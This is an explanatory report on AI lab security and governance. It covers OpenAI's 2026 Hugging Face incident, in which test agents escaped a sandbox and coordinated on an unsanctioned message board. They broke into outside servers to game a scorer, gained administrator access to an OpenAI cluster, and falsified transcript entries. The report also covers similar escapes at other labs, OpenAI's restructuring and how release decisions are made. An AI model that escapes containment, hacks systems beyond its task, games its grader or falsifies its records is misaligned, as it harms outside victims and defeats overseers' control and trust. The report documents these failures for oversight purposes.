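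The best-known thefts from the closed labs were thefts of knowledge. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. Metz (2024) revealed the breach in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer information had been stolen.

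Google's case was worse. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, spent about a year in 2022 and 2023 copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with technology companies in China. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026, according to the US Justice Department, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Yudkowsky's adequate project would have screened him before hiring him and shown him only what he needed to know.

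Securing the weights would not have prevented either theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a second set of five levels for protecting them. Such protection is much of what Yudkowsky meant by closure, but company policies on weight security mostly don't cover it.

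### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its AI agents were at hacking when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of an AI system leaving a test environment by itself and reaching a real outside system.

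OpenAI meant each agent to solve a hacking puzzle alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later reconstructed what happened. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents made contact on an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

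According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application at another cloud company. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Wijk and colleagues cite the test creators' estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Many already had the required answer but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version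 of the test made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence for 2026:

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help.
- Late May: An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to agents in a hacking test, and the on-call responders advise that the test need not stop.
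- 4 to 7 July: The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of the service, repairs it and resumes testing.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 19 and 20 July: A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with Hugging Face.
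- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part publicly.

OpenAI took eight days to notice a break-in by its own agents, and the victim announced it first. The delay was nearly eight weeks if counted from the first sighting in late May.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But its technical report says that responders had found the agents using a message board on 27 June. People at OpenAI had seen part of the problem at least twice, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected these observations. A stronger sandbox might have prevented the breach, but it would not have fixed this failure to connect the evidence.

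OpenAI also uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write out as they work. These might have caught the agents, but the company did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it was assessing its own monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

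Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way quickly joined in. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. OpenAI found some exceptions that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The reviewers also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Every case they caught was a small, obvious experiment, and they could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for containment generally, because labs rely on these records to find out what their agents have done.

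The reviewers acknowledged limits to the reliability of their findings. Agents' transcripts often ran to millions of words, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could look at. Their remit excluded the questions a security audit would have started with: whether the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how well OpenAI had investigated, and how good its planned fixes were. They had six days in OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how it had trained the research model. OpenAI did not pay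 the reviewers, and they praised the access it gave them as an excellent precedent.

The joint report also excluded the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the takeover was probably more important than the part his colleague had studied, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Indian Express. The report is therefore strong independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but the evidence about OpenAI's security still comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

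### The other labs

METR had already found similar problems in a review, published in May 2026, of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had let it study their most capable internal models. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

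After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI systems had gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The New York Times described the Anthropic and Meta cases as smaller in scale than OpenAI's.

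Anthropic said the cause was a badly configured test, in work that involved an outside security firm, Irregular. The firm has some standing in the field. When it was called Pattern Labs, someone from the firm co-wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights.

Miner (2026) argues in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* that the year's "escaped AI" headlines describe several different failures, most of them weaknesses in ordinary infrastructure. He classes the Anthropic case as a misconfigured test and the OpenAI one as agents exploiting their containment. The distinction is fair, since an agent that uses access left open by mistake has shown less skill than one that breaks out. But a lab is responsible for the tests it commissions, and Anthropic's models still attacked real organisations when they could reach them.

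OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage of the technical report. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise doubted that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat. A lab can survive an occasional mistake in configuring a test only if its agents reliably stay within their task rather than attacking whatever they can reach.

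### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred". It isolated the research model's weights, paused some training, and began building stricter sandboxes with less internet access. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement-learning runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June and is the most reassuring of the changes.

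Despite the controls, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access the following month, on 20 September, and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped the run. The incident was much smaller than the July breach.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also reasonably say that the public knows about these incidents largely because the companies disclosed them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained to the New York Times that such reporting is still voluntary. A count of known incidents would therefore make the most open companies look the least safe, and a lab that has reported nothing may not have looked for incidents.

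OpenAI fell well short of the 2017 bar, which allows no outside connection at all. For weeks, its agents repeatedly got onto the internet from an environment the company had described as isolated. RAND designed its security scale for thieves, but an agent inside a lab's network is in much the same position as a malicious employee, and SL3 on that scale includes defending against malicious employees. OpenAI's summary of the damage lists no stolen weights, but the agents had administrator access to a research cluster, so that part of the network probably did not meet SL3 in July 2026.

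## Control of OpenAI: the restructuring and its outside critics

OpenAI's staff let the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach continue. The staff were under a committee of part-time directors that is supposed to put safety ahead of profit. It belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and two state attorneys general insisted on its powers before letting the company restructure in October 2025.

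### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It had no shareholders. Its directors owed their duties to the mission and chose their own successors.

In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and employees. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Most directors had to be independent, meaning they held no stake in the business. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was endangering the mission, and investors had no vote on the decision.

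### Altman's dismissal and return

The board used this power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

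Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft and other investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, eventually signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

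By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

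Altman's dismissal was reversed without a court order. The directors had the legal power to fire him, but they could not run a frontier lab without its staff, and Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, computing power and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. The directors also arguably handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees almost no reason to take their side, and Toner did not say publicly until 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the board had published a documented case on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff, but it would still have depended on them and on Microsoft, an investor with no vote. Yudkowsky wanted people to count this kind of practical influence along with formal authority.

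### The plan to give up control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would get shares in the new company but would no longer control it. OpenAI said investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the sums it now needed.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that began with an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025, set out the legal case against the plan. Law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees signed the letter. A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and OpenAI's purpose is to make sure that AGI goes well for everyone. The signatories argued that control over a company that might build AGI serves this purpose better than any amount of money would,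 so even a fair price could not justify giving it up. The campaign also doubted that the nonprofit would keep the same mission, because OpenAI had described its future work as charitable initiatives in fields such as health care and education. (Some former employees made a similar case in a court brief.)

OpenAI countered that it needed the money to pursue its mission. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers added that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

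This is a good argument for having investors, but a weaker one for freeing the company from the nonprofit. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 with the nonprofit still formally in charge. By then the company had removed the cap on investors' returns, which may have been the change investors cared about most.

The letter went to the attorneys general because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings said she aimed to give the safety mission priority over the new company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it fair treatment, including financially.

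OpenAI gave way on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Jennings said that she and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, had prompted the decision. Ten days later, OpenAI replied to a separate petition in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

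### Ownership and control since October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. That left about 47% for employees and other investors.

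The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The table compares the three structures.

| | Before October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit | Shareholders, including the nonprofit | Nonprofit, through Class N shares |
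| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| What the company's directors must consider | The mission first | A balance of mission and returns | Only the mission on safety and security; a balance on other matters |

The full terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. Both documents describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. This leaves open whether shareholders could also remove a director, although only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

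### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The committee began as a much weaker body. OpenAI formed it in May 2024, soon after Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). According to OpenAI (2024), the committee was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. He was still a member that August, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would join. In September Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chairman.

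Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That makes the committee more powerful on paper than the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

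It is less clear whether the committee could order an end to a training run or an internal test. It may oversee and review how OpenAI develops models, but the strongest measure the memorandum lists is halting a release. The question matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The answer might be in the contract or in the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither.

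### Directors on both boards

The committee answers to the Foundation's board. Almost all of that board's members are also directors of the company, so they oversee themselves. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only exception. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get, but he has no vote there. Anthropic, by comparison, has a separate trust that appoints some of its directors.

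The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, OpenAI instead appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to the campaign's latest review, Not For Private Gain (2026).

In September, after that review, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, and would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He meets Delaware's condition. Under California's memorandum, the director who serves only on the nonprofit's board is supposed to be a "current" one, which, read literally, might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. It would be odd for California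 to object, since a newcomer is probably more independent than a director who gives up a seat on the company's board.

Christiano was unusually blunt for a new board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

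### The mission-only rule

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won. It is a much stricter duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have.

How the rule applies depends on who decides whether a question is about safety, and OpenAI has not explained which questions it counts. Releasing a model that helps with cyberattacks surely counts, but giving safety research less computing power might not. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

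The mission can also justify haste. The rule bars directors from considering investors' interest in a quick release, but a director can still vote for one because they believe humanity will be better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before a less careful rival.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's agreement is binding. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Senior people at the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its Class N shares.

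Notice does not give an attorney general a veto, however, and one who objected would have about three weeks to go to court or persuade OpenAI to stop. The memorandum sets no penalties. It also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N shares, and the Foundation keeps control only while it holds them. An attorney general can easily check whether OpenAI has filled a board seat or published a report, but would find it much harder to prove that directors who approved a dangerous model had been thinking about money.

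Reactions to the terms differed over how much formal control matters. Senator Chris Coons welcomed them because they kept a nonprofit in charge while giving the company the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, but the failure of that attempt supports his conclusion.

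### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it before he started xAI, sued over the restructuring. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*.

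The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some of the evidence still concerned governance. On one day, a former safety employee, a director who had voted to fire Altman, and an expert on nonprofit governance testified. Piedmont Exedra reported that each suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

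OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). The deciding issue was whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed, and the two sides disagreed about when that period began. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. According to the Daily Journal, the judge had twice refused to settle the timing question before trial and left it to the jury.

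On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had filed both claims too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge adopted it.

Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but no court approved of what the company had done or found that the attorneys general had been too lenient with it. Neither attorney general was a party, so the ruling doesn't limit how they can respond to a future breach of their conditions.

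Musk has said he will appeal. By August he had asked for the separate final judgment he needed to appeal immediately, but the judge had not granted it, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. The remaining claims mostly concern competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and the judge has sent the whole dispute to mediation.

### A stock market listing

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Altman has since suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027.

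A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. But Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive. Even if they did, directors would be under more pressure. In 2023, a few investors and several hundred employees with shares to sell were enough to defeat the board. Directors who halted a major release at a listed company would also have to face a falling share price and many more shareholders.

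### What the nonprofit has done with its powers

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, the most detailed outside check on the terms, covers 20 commitments. It lists OpenAI as complying with five and presumably complying with eight more, for which there was little or no public evidence either way. It lists three as potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were only partly met, unclear or not yet due. The reviewers are campaigners who opposed the original plan, so their failure to identify a definite breach counts in OpenAI's favour.

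Their complaint about staffing is serious. The committee's members are part-time, and the reviewers found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. It also had no chief executive. The Foundation has a remedy, because the memorandum lets its board settle any disagreement with the company about what support the Foundation reasonably needs. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see a need for more support. He testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

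The best evidence that the committee has used its authority also comes from the trial. Kolter testified under oath on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had never pushed back. His testimony counters Weissman's charge that the nonprofit never imposes anything. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Accepting a short delay to finish some tests is a much smaller concession than cancelling a product that investors are counting on. There is no public evidence that the committee has permanently blocked a release, or stopped a training run or an internal test.

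OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face affair, but did not say whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, when it could still have intervened. Kolter had not commented publicly by mid-September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents. OpenAI's first annual public report on its mission is due by late October 2026, but the attorneys general did not require the report to describe the committee's work.

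## Who inside a lab can stop a release

Most release decisions are made well below board level. Employees test the model and write up the results, and an executive decides whether to ship it. An objection from safety staff that the model isn't ready matters only if someone can make that executive wait.

### From a worrying test to a decision

Suppose a test suggests that a new model is close to a capability threshold, perhaps because it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the policies that the three leading labs had in 2025, this is roughly what would happen next:

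| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff who test for catastrophic risks | Staff who test for catastrophic risks | Staff preparing a "safety case" |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Nobody in particular; colleagues and outside experts may comment | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate" governance body |
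| Who can overrule | The board and its safety committee | The board | Not stated |
| Who is told | The board's safety committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before release | Governments, in some severe cases |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, can endorse a release, ask for more tests or ask for stronger protections. The group then sends its guidance to OpenAI's leadership "for final decisions", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership, meaning chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, reject the advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members. If Altman overrules the group, only the board could stop him. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group.

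OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its upcoming model Astra neared the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before employees start using a model for practical work and another before customers get it. The first review is welcome, because the institute had criticised OpenAI for assessing internal use only after it was widespread. But OpenAI did not say who conducts the reviews, and it wrote that their conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation was a regular step in the 2025 framework. The "may" could just be loose wording in a blog post, but if it is deliberate, some models could now advance without the group seeing them.

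Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, together decided whether a model had stayed below the threshold and whether to deploy it. Before a release, they had to send their decision, the test report and any comments to the board and to the trust that appoints some board members. Neither body had to approve the release, but both had time to object. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer.

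Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper than OpenAI's, because the safety official makes the decision jointly with the chief executive rather than only advising him. But the policy did not say who would decide if the two disagreed, and the officer is not very independent. A bank would not let its head of trading also serve as chief risk officer, but in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who has to judge models that his own side of the company builds.

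### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Flynn and colleagues describe how the company reviews them before launching a model that has reached a threshold, but they don't say who conducts the review or who can refuse a launch. In April 2026 the company added a set of lower warning levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

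The company's February 2025 framework was a little more specific. It called for approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the first, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the second. But the framework leaves unclear which council has to approve a model, and whether one council could refuse a model that another had approved. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that its reviewers also could not establish which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

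Google DeepMind also has no independent owner to appeal to. It is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, at one point modelled on those of nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and the combined lab now makes the models for Google's own products.

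No published rule would let Hassabis block a Gemini release that Pichai wanted. He might still stop it, since Google would find him very hard to replace, but his successor might not have that personal influence.

### Risk officers and auditors

Other dangerous or heavily regulated industries assign oversight to formal roles rather than relying on individual personalities. Banks, for example, employ a chief risk officer, a senior manager whose job is to challenge the people who bring in the money. They also have internal auditors, who check whether the company follows its own rules and usually report to the board. SaferAI looked for both roles in the twelve safety frameworks it scored.

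Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer, and gave G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies received no credit. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. In many of the companies' frameworks, the researchers couldn't work out who made the final decision or had a veto.

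Like any large listed company, Alphabet has internal auditors. Since SaferAI reads only the frameworks, Google DeepMind's low governance score could mean either that those auditors never look at AI safety or just that its framework doesn't mention them. Anthropic's 75% is probably too high, because the company earned it by documenting the role, and the scoring takes little account of Kaplan's other job.

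### The safety teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI has the longest public record for checking whether practice matched written policy. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. OpenAI's total was growing fast, so the promised amount would be a smaller share of its later computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

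By then the team no longer existed. Leike had left within hours of Sutskever, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, and OpenAI had moved the remaining members into its general research organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that summer that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of AGI were left. OpenAI has not published its own count.

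Two more OpenAI teams later closed. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but that Brundage did not say where the other staff were going. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam has since left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

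None of these three teams could block a release, so closing them did not remove a veto. Their bargaining position was also weak. Fortune reported that Superalignment could not get the chips the company had publicly promised it, even with a co-founder leading the team.

The Preparedness team mattered more for releases. OpenAI created it under its first framework, in December 2023, to test models for catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor had left the team by April 2025. OpenAI announced neither change, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A spokesperson said at the time that the Safety Advisory Group now handled governance, with leaders serving one-year terms, and that several teams shared the preparedness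 work.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle risks such as biological and cyber risk separately. OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The disagreement is mostly about whether this still counts as a team. The distinction would matter in practice if a model were moderately dangerous in several ways at once and nobody below Jain was responsible for assessing the combined risk.

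In a larger change, also in July, chief research officer Mark Chen placed all of OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety, according to a Wired report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left, and Jain replaced him. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left that month.

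### Dismissals

Safety staff can use whatever authority they have only if they think they won't be fired for objecting. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

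At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, linked the three to the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which Korbak had been METR's technical contact. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust", and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. The three deny wrongdoing in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, among others.

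The reasons are again mostly confidential. But Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which the company now presents as part of its stricter release process, so OpenAI lost one of the people running that process within months of the breach. If the letter is right that OpenAI was still writing its rules on outside investigators during the investigation, the remaining staff have good reason to be unsure what they may tell the next investigator.

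### Less time to test

If the launch date leaves testers no time to find a problem, the executive who set it has no objection to overrule. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

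Heidecke answered that automation had allowed OpenAI to strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The answer has some merit, since OpenAI now updates its models far more often, many of the updates are small, and a computer can rerun a thousand known questions overnight. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing unforeseen ones. OpenAI says experts still do slower "deep dives", though it would help to know how many days they get for them.

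### Models that companies held back

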